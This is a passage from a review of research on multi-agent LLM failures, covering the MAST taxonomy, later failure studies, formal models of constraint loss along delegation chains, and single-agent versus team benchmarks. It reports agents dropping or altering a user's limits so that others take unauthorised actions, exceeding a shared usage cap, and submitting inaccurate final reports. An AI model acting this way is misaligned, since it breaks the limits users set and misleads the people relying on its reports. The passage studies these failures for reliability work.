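Earlier versions of the paper gave different shares of failures for inter-agent misalignment: 31.4% in March 2025, 36.9% in April, and 32.35% in the third version. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review, still quotes the April figures of about 42% for specification issues (the older name for system design issues) and 37% for inter-agent misalignment.

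The category names can also mislead, because a failure to meet a user requirement counts as a system design issue even if the agents dropped the requirement while working. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, the user asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but ChatDev produced one that takes the coordinates of the starting and final squares.

### How many of these failures concern the user's intent

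Seven of the fourteen modes could involve losing what the user wanted. An agent may break a stated requirement, guess when it should have asked, pursue a different goal, lose information it once had, or lack information that another agent holds. The next table shows these modes in each of the three versions.

| Failure mode | March 2025, 151 traces | April 2025, over 200 traces | Third version, 1,642 traces |
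|---|---|---|---|
| Disobey task specification | 15.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 2.1% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | 5.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | 5.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Information withholding | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| All seven modes | 41.4% | 37.3% | 33.75% |
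| History, reset, withholding and ignored input | 18.6% | 7.5% | 7.75% |

In the third version, the seven modes account for about a third of the failures. The bottom row covers failures where information existed somewhere in the system but did not reach, stay with or influence the agent that needed it. These make up only 7.75% of all failures, and withheld information makes up less than 1%. Repeated steps and failure to stop are together more than three times as common as the failures in the bottom row.

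Most of the rest of inter-agent misalignment has other causes. Reasoning-action mismatch contributes 13.2 of the category's 32.35 percentage points, and it doesn't require a second agent. An agent makes this error by itself if it decides to create the billing database in Frankfurt and then selects Virginia in the tool call. In the first version of the paper, Cemri and colleagues excluded text repetition from the taxonomy because a single model can also show it. If they had excluded reasoning-action mismatch for the same reason, the category would have made up about 22% of the remaining failures.

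Even the 7.75% is only partly about intent. In the paper's main example of withheld information, a supervisor in AppWorld tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tries the email address anyway and reports only that the login failed. Both agents are still trying to do what the user wanted, but they can't log in.

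These counts therefore don't support the claim that lost context is the main problem, at least in the systems that MAST covers. They can't show that it is a minor problem either, because one lost constraint can fit several modes. Suppose the copying subagent knows that customer data must stay in the EU but leaves this out of its brief to the backup agent, and the backups end up in Virginia. An annotator could mark this as withheld information, a broken task specification, or a failure to verify the result. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that failures with different causes can look alike, and that their automatic annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms. If every broken specification had begun as lost information, the 7.75% would rise to nearly 20%.

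The choice of systems also affects the result. When two AG2 agents solve a school maths problem, they share one conversation and the whole request is only a few sentences long, so there is little information to lose and no separate brief that could omit it. The mix of traces seems to make a large difference. In the first version, which used the same fourteen modes, the four kinds of information loss made up 18.6% of failures, more than twice the later figure.

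*ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from failures in MAST's inter-agent category, notes that agents often fail to combine information even after successfully exchanging it. For example, an agent might receive the EU rule but not connect it with the choice of a backup region, and a longer brief would not help with that.

### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. In AG2, a student agent and an assistant agent worked on 200 maths problems, and the researchers repeated each experiment six times. A clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4, and from 84.25% to 89% with GPT-4o. Replacing the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier worked no better than the clearer prompt with GPT-4o, at 88.83%, and worse with GPT-4, at 85.5%. The GPT-4 gain over the original setup was not statistically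 significant.

ChatDev was asked to write 32 small programs, such as a chess game or a body-mass calculator, and at first only 25% were correct. The researchers noticed that the product officer agent sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive agent before covering all the constraints. They rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and they told the reviewers to look for cases specific to the task. Success rose to 34.4%. In another repair, they let work return for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the reviews were satisfied, which brought success to 40.6%.

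Out of 32 programs, these percentages amount to 8, 11 and 13 correct programs, so the largest gain is five. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the same repairs raised ChatDev's score only from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%. The researchers concluded that such repairs help but are not enough to make the systems reliable.

The ChatDev repair suggests that comparing the result with the request helps preserve the user's intent, even without removing a handoff. Cemri and colleagues describe the more successful change as an additional check against the task's high-level objectives. Before that, the reviewers often checked only whether the code compiled or had comments, so ChatDev could approve a chess program that accepted illegal moves. The researchers did not test a version with fewer agents or a shorter chain.

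The repair experiments used the same model before and after each repair, so they show that design matters for a given model, but not how many of the failures a better model would avoid. The repairs used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the wider dataset also includes Claude 3 models, all several generations old by autumn 2026. The rates of step repetition and failure to stop, two of the most common failure modes, seem especially likely to have changed with newer models.

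### Failures outside MAST

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) studied failures that developers had reported on GitHub. They extracted 1,196 failure episodes, each a single fault with its symptom and context, from 229 repositories. They started with a list of failure types drawn from 397 examples in the academic literature and added a type when several GitHub episodes fitted none of the existing ones. The final list has 65 types. A software engineer labelled the episodes, with a second reading from a language model, and two people independently labelled a sample of 150 to test the labels.

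Under their mapping, 63% of the GitHub episodes belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. When they examined 50 episodes individually, they judged that 39 fit no MAST mode. The GitHub failures cluster around carrying out actions, and many involve tools, programming interfaces and infrastructure. For instance, an agent's valid request may fail because an external service has changed its interface.

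This difference is partly due to scope, since the GitHub data include single agents, which cannot have coordination failures. All fourteen MAST modes have a counterpart on the longer list, and MAST distinguishes coordination failures more finely. Still, anyone who uses MAST to decide what to fix first could overlook the faults that developers report most often.

Li and colleagues warn that their GitHub counts may be biased toward the failures people report. Their search terms included "timeout", "crash" and "invalid output". A crash produces an error message that a developer can paste into a report, but a user whose backups are stored in the wrong country gets no message and may not discover the broken constraint for months. The data also end between May and August 2025, before nested subagents were common in commercial products.

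### Errors in runs that succeed

Researchers who study only failed runs cannot tell which errors cause failure and which are just common. Two taxonomies from autumn 2026 also include successful runs. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) searched 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST's dataset, for "implicit failures", local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected every step, and human annotators checked a sample.

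It found such errors in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. Failed tool calls and wrong actions made up almost half of them. Misunderstandings of the task, role, constraints or setting made up only 2.8%, but this may understate how often agents lose the user's intent. The definition leaves out errors that decided the outcome, and a misunderstood task is quite likely to do that. Human auditors also found 21 errors that the model had missed. The missed and disputed cases often required evidence from distant parts of the trace, as would a constraint that is left out of the first brief and broken hours later.

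Huang and colleagues also traced what happened after each error. In 17.6% of cases, agents carried the mistake forward unrepaired. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% and found a way around it in another 14.3%. An orchestrator redirected the work in 9.8%, and a peer repaired the damage in 1.4%. Most of the remaining errors were trivial. An additional agent can catch mistakes as well as introduce them, but these figures don't show whether orchestrators are better than peers at catching mistakes, since not every system had both.

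The researchers then tested whether the errors mattered. They restored a run to the point of an error, replaced the faulty step with a corrected one and let the system continue. For comparison, they also restarted runs without corrections. Among failed MetaGPT runs on multiple-choice questions, the share that then succeeded was 46.2 percentage points higher with the correction than with a plain restart. On the same test, the gain was 41 points for AG2 and 27.8 for ChatDev. AG2 also gained 23 points on olympiad maths. There was no clear benefit on school maths, general assistant tasks or difficult web research. Researchers could use this method to study intent directly, by restoring a run to the moment before a brief goes out, adding the missing EU rule and seeing whether the backups still go to Virginia.

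Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. They collected 3,211 failed multi-round debates run with open-weight models, on subjects from medicine to programming. A small language model summarized each debate and proposed error labels. The researchers grouped the labels into a taxonomy with six main categories and compared the results with human annotations of 200 debates.

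Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of the failed debates, and made errors in reaching a group decision in 83.4%. But 91.2% of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The largest difference was in what the researchers call persistent wrong framing, where the group keeps working from a mistaken view of the question even after receiving a correction. This appeared in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

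This resembles misunderstanding what a user wants, but the tasks have fixed answers and no separate limits on how the agents may reach them. Pitre and colleagues varied one part of the design at a time on the same questions, which makes the study useful here. Access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Adding a hierarchy made the groups change their answers less but did not reduce failures overall. However, a hierarchy in a debate organises discussion of a shared question, which differs from delegation through a series of briefs.

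### Changed limits among current agents

The taxonomy most relevant to keeping the user's intent covers agents that work for different people. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, with tasks such as legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions, and could communicate with the others only by sending messages. The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers tagged events automatically, read the traces to code the agents' behaviour, and checked important claims against logs of the agents' actions.

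They identified twenty failure modes. One, "scope distortion", directly describes intent lost in delegation. An agent delegates part of its work but drops, narrows or broadens an instruction from the person it represents, such as a price ceiling, a cap on contract renewals or the need for approval. Another agent then takes an action that the person never authorised. MAST has no separate mode for this, so such cases would be split among broken specifications, withheld information and perhaps derailment.

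Related failures occur when agents report back. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent refetching a document or returning to a source to check another agent's factual claim. An orchestrator that behaved like this would accept "all backups are in the EU" without checking. Lead agents also often submitted their work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In one legal scenario, the final report stated that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent had it and the lead agent had never asked for it.

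The main findings are about how agents find one another, whether they check claims and what the final score misses, so they don't establish that scope distortion is the dominant failure. The setting is also harder than ordinary delegation, where subagents working for one user can often read the same files and their orchestrator can show them the whole request. But the study shows that agents using recent models still change a person's limits when they delegate, so the problem is hard to dismiss as a weakness of GPT-4o.

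### Why these counts cannot isolate depth

MAST's percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a system fails. Suppose 8 of a system's 100 failures come from lost information. If a better model halves the other 92 and these 8 remain, their share rises from 8% to about 15%, although users lose information as often as before. A nested system could also drop twice as many constraints as a flat one and show the same share, if its other failures doubled too. To compare architectures, researchers need the number of dropped constraints per run or, better, per constraint the user set.

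MAST contains only multi-agent traces, so its 11.8% for broken specifications can't show how many of those requirements a single agent doing the same tasks would also have broken. Kim and colleagues apply MAST's categories in a comparison that includes single agents. The GitHub study also includes single agents, but they are different programs with different jobs, so they aren't a control.

None of the studies behind these taxonomies varied delegation depth while holding the rest of the system constant. Cemri and colleagues warn that even the failure counts for different frameworks are not directly comparable, because the frameworks worked on different tasks. A difference between HyperAgent's counts and AG2's could come from the planner, the number of agents, or the task, since HyperAgent repaired software and AG2 solved equations. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent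 Systems* (2026) points out that, as a result, a developer who knows a system's architecture still can't tell from MAST which failures the system is most likely to have.

Most of the studies also begin by asking whether the task succeeded. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), which tests whether teams pursuing business goals neglect ethical constraints, places MAST among studies of failures that reduce a system's capabilities. An annotator using MAST can mark a broken limit only if the task contains that limit and the annotator notices the violation. Chess programs and maths problems contain few limits like those users set on payments, deletions or personal data, so even a perfect reading of those traces would find few cases of agents losing such a limit.

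## What formal models predict about longer chains

Researchers can vary the depth of delegation in a formal model while holding everything else fixed, which they can't do with the failure counts. But the model's predictions are only as reliable as its assumptions, and the simplest model of delegation makes strong assumptions.

### How a small loss compounds

Suppose each handoff loses a given requirement with probability ε and keeps it with probability 1 − ε. The second handoff can pass on only what the first one delivered, so the requirement survives both with probability (1 − ε)². A chain of k handoffs therefore loses it with probability

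L(k) = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

In the model, each handoff loses an average share ε of the remaining constraints, so the expected share retained at depth d is R(d) = (1 − ε)^d.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the formula to chains of AI agents. With ε = 0.03, the loss is 14.1% over five handoffs and 26.3% over ten. The book presents this as a conceptual model, uses the 3% as an illustration, and lists how such losses compound in real systems as an open question.

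Ten handoffs is also far more than current products use by default. At the same ε, one handoff (the default limit in Codex) loses 3%, and three (the default in Claude Code) lose 8.7%. At such low depths the loss grows almost linearly, by a little under three percentage points with each new layer.

The number of requirements matters as much as the number of handoffs. The billing request has three requirements: keep the public interface, keep the data in the EU and delete nothing. If each has an independent 3% chance of being lost at every handoff, the chance of losing at least one in a single handoff is 8.7%, the same as the chance of losing a single requirement over three handoffs. With three requirements and three handoffs, the chance of losing at least one is 24%.

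Economists usually attribute losses in delegation to conflicting interests, such as when a manager would rather avoid effort than serve the shareholders. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that AI agents have no conflicting interests and find three other sources of loss. The written goal is incomplete, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also reads material that the user never sees and might have rejected. Finally, the user sees the results but not the steps that led to them.

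### Williamson's model of the firm

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why companies don't grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. In a company with n levels, an instruction passes through n − 1 handoffs from top to bottom. If α is the same at every level, the loss is 1 − α^(n−1), which is the formula above with α = 1 − ε. Williamson stressed that some control is lost even if everyone in the company wants the same thing.

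His evidence for the mechanism came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a text or a drawing along a chain. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Bartlett as saying that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, although participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

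Bartlett's results for names and numbers may not apply to details such as "Frankfurt" or a spending cap in an agent's instructions, because his participants had to work from memory and an agent can copy a sentence word for word. For anything an agent copies, ε could be close to zero. The larger risk is that the agent treats a requirement as irrelevant to the subtask and leaves it out.

Williamson then weighed the loss against the cost of staff. If every manager directs s people, each new level multiplies the workforce by s but useful output by only αs. The wage bill therefore grows faster than revenue, and beyond some number of levels, adding another reduces profit. That number is higher when α is higher. In an agent system, tokens take the place of wages.

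In Williamson's model, a company adds levels to hire more people. A user with a fixed job can instead arrange the same number of workers in a wide, shallow system or a narrow, deep one. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give the example of a company with a hundred workers. If each manager can handle ten people, the company needs three levels. If each can handle only five, it needs four, but each manager has more time for each subordinate and may lose less at each handoff, so the total loss could be higher or lower.

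### Eight workers, one layer or three

Suppose a job needs eight workers. A flat system has one orchestrator that briefs all eight. A nested system could be a binary tree of depth 3, in which the first agent briefs two others, those two brief four, and those four brief the eight workers. The table assumes that every handoff has the same 3% chance of corrupting the brief.

| | One orchestrator, eight workers | Binary tree of depth 3 |
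|---|---|---|
| Handoffs in total | 8 | 14 |
| Handoffs before a worker receives its brief | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that a given worker's brief is corrupted | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| Chance that at least one handoff fails | 21.6% | 34.7% |
| Average number of workers with a corrupted brief | 0.24 | 0.70 |

A tree with two managers, each directing four workers, falls in between. Any given worker's brief has a 5.9% chance of being corrupted, and the chance that at least one handoff fails is 26.3%.

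Which row matters depends on the constraint. A single backup in Virginia breaks the EU rule, so for that rule the chance that any handoff fails matters most. For a research report that can tolerate one weak section, the risk to each worker is more informative. Failures in the tree also come in groups, because an error in one of the two top briefs reaches four workers. When at least one handoff fails, the errors reach an average of two workers in the tree and 1.1 in the flat system.

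Giving both systems the same ε favours the flat one, because its orchestrator has to write eight briefs where each manager in the tree writes two. Suppose this extra work raises the orchestrator's loss per brief to ε′. The two systems are equally likely to have at least one failed handoff when

(1 − ε′)^8 = 0.97^14

which gives ε′ ≈ 5.2%. Above that, the tree is less likely to suffer any failure at all, although each flat worker remains safer than its nested counterpart until ε′ reaches 8.7%. So width and depth both matter, and a designer who removes a layer without reducing the number of workers must give at least one agent more briefs to write.

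### When the assumptions fail

These figures are based on three assumptions, any of which may be wrong: losses are independent, ε is the same at each level, and a lost requirement never comes back.

If the same model writes every brief, it will probably drop the same kinds of requirement. Suppose one requirement in ten is fragile and has a 30% chance of being dropped at each handoff, while the other nine always survive. The average loss at the first handoff is still 3%, but the loss after ten handoffs is only 9.7% instead of 26.3%, because most of the fragile requirements are lost early and the others are safe. For a given average loss at the first handoff, such differences between requirements always make the total loss after later handoffs smaller than the formula predicts.

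Losses can also speed up along a chain. The instruction "prefer EU regions" is easier to ignore than "EU only", so a weakened requirement may have a higher ε at the next handoff. Researchers have examined this possibility for companies. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* is one of the studies that let control deteriorate from level to level. It describes simulations of hierarchies with 3 to 11 levels and compares remedies such as mentoring and a second, parallel hierarchy.

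Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated one superior and one subordinate exchanging instructions and reports over 100 rounds. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs. It never collapsed in an earlier version of the model. They considered that unrealistic, so they made distortion grow faster as the information got worse. They based this change on experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. The collapse therefore depends on the added assumption, and they write that the model proves nothing by itself.

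The assumption that lost requirements are never recovered is the weakest one for AI agents. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it for companies, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. They reject a 1980 model by the economists Marris and Mueller, in which effective monitoring keeps errors from accumulating. But an agent with a poor copy may be able to look up the original, for example in the project's standing instruction files. If an agent that receives a flawed brief restores the missing requirement 20% of the time, the loss after ten handoffs is 12.1%, and it never exceeds 13% however long the chain.

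Deliberate checks have a larger effect. If a check at each handoff catches and repairs 80% of losses, ε falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the loss over ten handoffs falls from 26.3% to about 5.8%. In the eight-worker tree, the chance that at least one handoff fails drops to 8.1%, compared with 21.6% in the flat system without checks. With these numbers, adding good checks reduces the chance of a failure more than removing two layers does.

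In theory, a single check at the end that catches and repairs 80% of losses would do about as well, leaving a loss of 5.3% after ten handoffs. But by then the agents may already have copied the customer data to Virginia. The checker is also usually another agent that can make mistakes, so Darapaneni and colleagues want at least one agent in the chain to verify against an independent source.

### When each agent is right and the team is wrong

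A checker that reads only the brief cannot notice a rule that the brief leaves out. *Global Coherence* states this limit as a theorem. An agent can guarantee a valid action only if the same action is valid in every situation consistent with what the agent knows.

Suppose the backup agent knows only that it should set up nightly backups. The user's data might have to stay in the EU, or the user's contract might require storage in the United States. Any region the agent picks would be wrong in at least one of these cases. If the only possibilities were an EU rule and no rule, the agent could safely default to an EU region such as Frankfurt.

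When k situations look the same and each needs a different action, no strategy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k. Longer reasoning doesn't raise this limit, and neither does a debate among agents that all lack the same fact. Yet a single word can supply the missing information, for example when the choice is among four regions.

In an experiment reported in *Global Coherence*, a language model had to work out the current state of a setting that three teams had changed and reverted. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, about what guessing would achieve, even with more reasoning, reviewers or majority votes. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. The tasks were designed so that the answer couldn't be inferred without that fact, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but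 doesn't show how often real briefs omit such a fact.

In a delegation chain, the first agent usually still has the EU rule, so the team as a whole has the information, and the theorem does not show that failure is inevitable.

Agents can also fail jointly even when each has all the information about its own part. Suppose the copying must finish before the backups start, the backups must finish before the tests start, and the tests must finish before the copying starts. A schedule can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three, so agents that compare plans only in pairs may miss the conflict.

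*Global Coherence* uses a result from database theory to show that pairwise checks are guaranteed to work exactly when the overlaps between the agents' areas form a tree, with no loops. One orchestrator that holds everything its workers share meets this condition, but three teams that each share an interface with the other two do not.

A nested system can also meet the condition, but more agents have to hold the shared information. If two workers both depend on the format of invoice amounts, every agent on the path between them in the delegation tree has to hold that format. In the flat system, the orchestrator is the only agent on that path. In the binary tree of depth 3, workers in opposite halves have five agents between them, and any of these could lose or change the format.

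Limits on a team's total use need separate treatment because agents can exceed them together even when each acts validly. If a team may use 10 units and two agents each see that none have been used, each can validly use 6, which brings the total to 12. In a benchmark task described in *Global Coherence*, a team shared a limit of 20 command runs and exceeded it in all five trials. When every agent could see the current count, the team still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the surrounding software refused the twenty-first run, the team never exceeded it. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but the difference is large. Flattening the team would not have removed the problem, since two workers under one orchestrator can exceed a shared limit in the same way.

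### How one error spreads

The compounding formula follows instructions in one direction, from the user down to a worker. Agents also send reports back up and read one another's messages, so a mistake can circulate. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like the spread of an infection. For agent i, s_i(t) is the probability that it relies on a particular false claim in round t. The next round is

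s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − βs_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that one such agent passes on the claim, and δ is the rate at which agents drop or correct it. While the claim is still rare, it spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms, measures how strongly the connections feed messages back through the network.

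In the eight-worker example, this favours the deeper system. If messages travel both ways along every link, ρ(A) is about 2.83 for the flat team and 2.29 for the binary tree. In the flat team, the single orchestrator reads messages from all eight workers and writes to all of them, so one worker's false claim can reach everyone in two steps. If messages travel only downwards, ρ(A) is zero in both systems. An error at the top still reaches the workers, but it doesn't keep circulating.

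The ranking shouldn't carry much weight, though. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real agent teams, the correction rate δ was between 0 and 0.025, so almost any network with feedback passes the threshold. The false claim eventually reached all the agents in the centralised teams, 98% in the decentralised ones and 92% in the layered ones. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the structure, and the researchers could set it only after observing each kind of team. The close fit therefore shows that the equation can describe a cascade, but is weaker evidence that it can predict one.

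The model also covers only part of what can happen to a user's intent. It describes how a false statement such as "the user accepts any region" can spread between agents, but not what happens when an agent omits an EU rule, which leaves nothing for other agents to repeat.

### What deep recursion can compute

The models so far mostly describe the losses from a longer chain. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) examine the possible gains by studying a language model that can call itself. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one for a subproblem. When the subproblem is solved, the model discards the working and returns only the answer to the paused context. The model can make further calls from the new context, so many paused contexts can be in storage while it reads one at a time.

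They compare this with systems that work in a single context and summarise it when it gets full. If the number of nested calls has a fixed limit, recursion can solve no more than the best single-context system, because all the contexts together hold only a fixed multiple of what one window holds. If the nesting can grow with the problem, the total memory can become enormous while each window stays small.

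Let S be the size of the context window. With fixed depth, the system can solve the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to S. With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, a number that grows exponentially with S. Computer scientists widely believe that unlimited depth therefore lets the system solve more problems, but nobody has proved it.

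Recursion could matter when a system has to decide whether a board game position is winning. The system has to try a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. A recursive model can give each position its own small context and pass back only "win" or "lose".

This is a strong case for depth in principle, but it does not favour current nested products over flat ones. The theorem puts a limit of one layer and a limit of five in the same class, because both are fixed. The extra power appears only when depth grows with the size of the problem, and the depth required may be exponential.

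The proof also assumes that the model makes every call correctly and returns the right answer. If each call had a 0.1% chance of an uncorrected error, a computation with a thousand calls would avoid such errors only 37% of the time. The hardest problems covered by the theorem could need far more calls.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model to evaluate Go positions on a 4×4 board by imitating an exact solver. On positions like those in training, the recursive version reproduced the solver's whole search 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a version that wrote everything out in one context. On positions that required longer searches, most of the recursive version's searches contained a mistake, but it still reproduced 38.5% of them in full, compared with 5.6% for a version that erased and summarised its work and 1% for the single-context version.

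In their other experiment, which used logic puzzles, the researchers put the original problem at the top of every context so that each call included the overall goal. Their theorem on deep recursion also holds for this variant, so the computational gain from depth doesn't require agents to retell the goal from one level to the next, the step where the compounding formula predicts losses. However, the copied problem takes up space in every context window, and a logic puzzle is short and complete, unlike the long conversations Yan had in mind when he doubted that copying the request would be enough.

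## Single agents against teams with equal compute

Anthropic's research system beat a single agent by 90.2% but used nearly four times as many tokens, so its lead doesn't show whether delegation itself helps. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving single agents and teams equal budgets on six kinds of task. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark.

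### Five architectures, none deeper than one layer

The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents in the main experiments.

| Name in the study | How the agents work | Delegation depth |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one history | 0 |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 0, in three parallel copies |
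| Decentralized | Three equals debate for three rounds and look for a consensus | None (a peer team) |
| Centralized | One orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 1 |
| Hybrid | One orchestrator directs three subagents, which can also message one another | 1 |

The researchers gave all five designs the same tools and task prompts. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

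The next table compares the teams' average success rates with the single agent's. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on the finance questions means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task and benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator (centralized) | Range across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% to +9.2% |
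| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

Averaged over all teams and tasks, the change was −0.3%. Choosing a single agent over an orchestrated team would have lost a lot of performance on the finance questions and almost none on the other five benchmarks. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. The margin of error for one model with one architecture is about ±20 percentage points, so the small average loss on software engineering may not be real.

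### Why finance gained and planning lost

Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the traces. In PlanCraft, set in the game Minecraft, an agent might have to craft a wall from diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and makes the wall. In the orchestrated team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step task.

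In a finance task about a merger, the single agent ran its searches one at a time, starting with the news and then the company's official filings, and didn't cover enough ground. The orchestrator split the work among three subagents that could work in parallel, giving news and regulation to one, the filings to another and the effect on operations to the third, and then combined their findings.

The researchers rated the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, at 0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone can't explain the opposite results. The difference seems to come from whether the parts of a task depend on one another. The billing migration would fall in between, because agents could rewrite the service's queries in parallel, but nobody can copy the customer data until someone has converted the schema.

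### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to lower the success rate once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain while coordination overhead stays the same. They report that the rule fitted 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work.

The results for individual models, which also include Gemini 3 Flash, support the rule better when the single agent scores 45% or more. In all nine such cases, the orchestrated team did worse. In the nine cases below 45%, the team did better five times, equally well twice and worse twice. A high single-agent score is therefore a fair reason not to add an orchestrator, but a low score is not much of a reason to add one.

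The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers fitted an equation to all 260 configurations, and the term behind the threshold was significant at first (p = 0.004). It lost significance (p = 0.105) when they accounted for the dependence between results from the same benchmark. They still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, because the single agent's own score remained significant. But that score's coefficient is positive, so it shows that systems in general do better on tasks where a single agent does well, not whether adding agents hurts performance.

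The results for OpenAI's models on the finance questions are a clear exception to the 45% threshold. The single agent averaged 46.5%, and the orchestrated team reached 79%. A developer whose task divides as easily as those questions should probably give more weight to this result than to the threshold.

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation among configurations it was not fitted to. A simpler version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little predictive power.

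Kim and colleagues then tried the equation on three newer models doing web research. It picked the hybrid team as the best design every time, and was wrong every time. The actual results were more favourable to orchestrators than the averages for older models:

| Model | Single agent | One orchestrator | Peer team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
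| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The three-point difference for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance, but the gains for the Gemini models are evidence against the simple view that better models stop benefiting from teams. All three models scored the same on the researchers' capability index, so the index did not predict which would gain most. These models are no longer new, and one benchmark is a narrow basis for predicting how their successors will behave.

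### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of steps, but the teams took far more turns in practice. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, while independent agents took 11.4 in total, the peer team 26.1, the orchestrated team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The study reports the increase as an "overhead" of 58% to 515%. It describes overhead in one place as a count of messages between agents, but the percentages measure extra turns. Independent agents have an overhead of 58% even though they send one another no messages.

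The token figures are also hard to reconcile with equal budgets. The single agent and the orchestrated team had success rates of 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The step limits in the appendix were also unequal, at ten for the single agent and 45 in total for the orchestrator's three subagents.

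Unequal resources affect the interpretation of a team's gains and losses differently. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for judging such comparisons. If a single agent does as well as a team while using no more resources, the team's structure has brought no gain over it. If the team wins, the result demonstrates a gain from structure only when the single agent had at least as many resources. Otherwise, the cause of the win is undetermined.

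By this rule, the teams' losses in planning are solid evidence, because the teams did worse despite taking more turns. The finance gain is less clear, because part of it may come from dividing the work and part from running more searches than a single agent that stopped after a handful. Anthropic's 90.2% gain is unclear for the same reason.

Besides unequal compute, the choice of tasks helps explain why vendors' results look so different from an average of −0.3%. Anthropic tested its system on research that splits into separate searches, which suits a team. Kim and colleagues found a gain nearly as large on finance research, which splits the same way, but they also included planning and coding tasks that suit teams badly.

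### What the error-amplification figures measure

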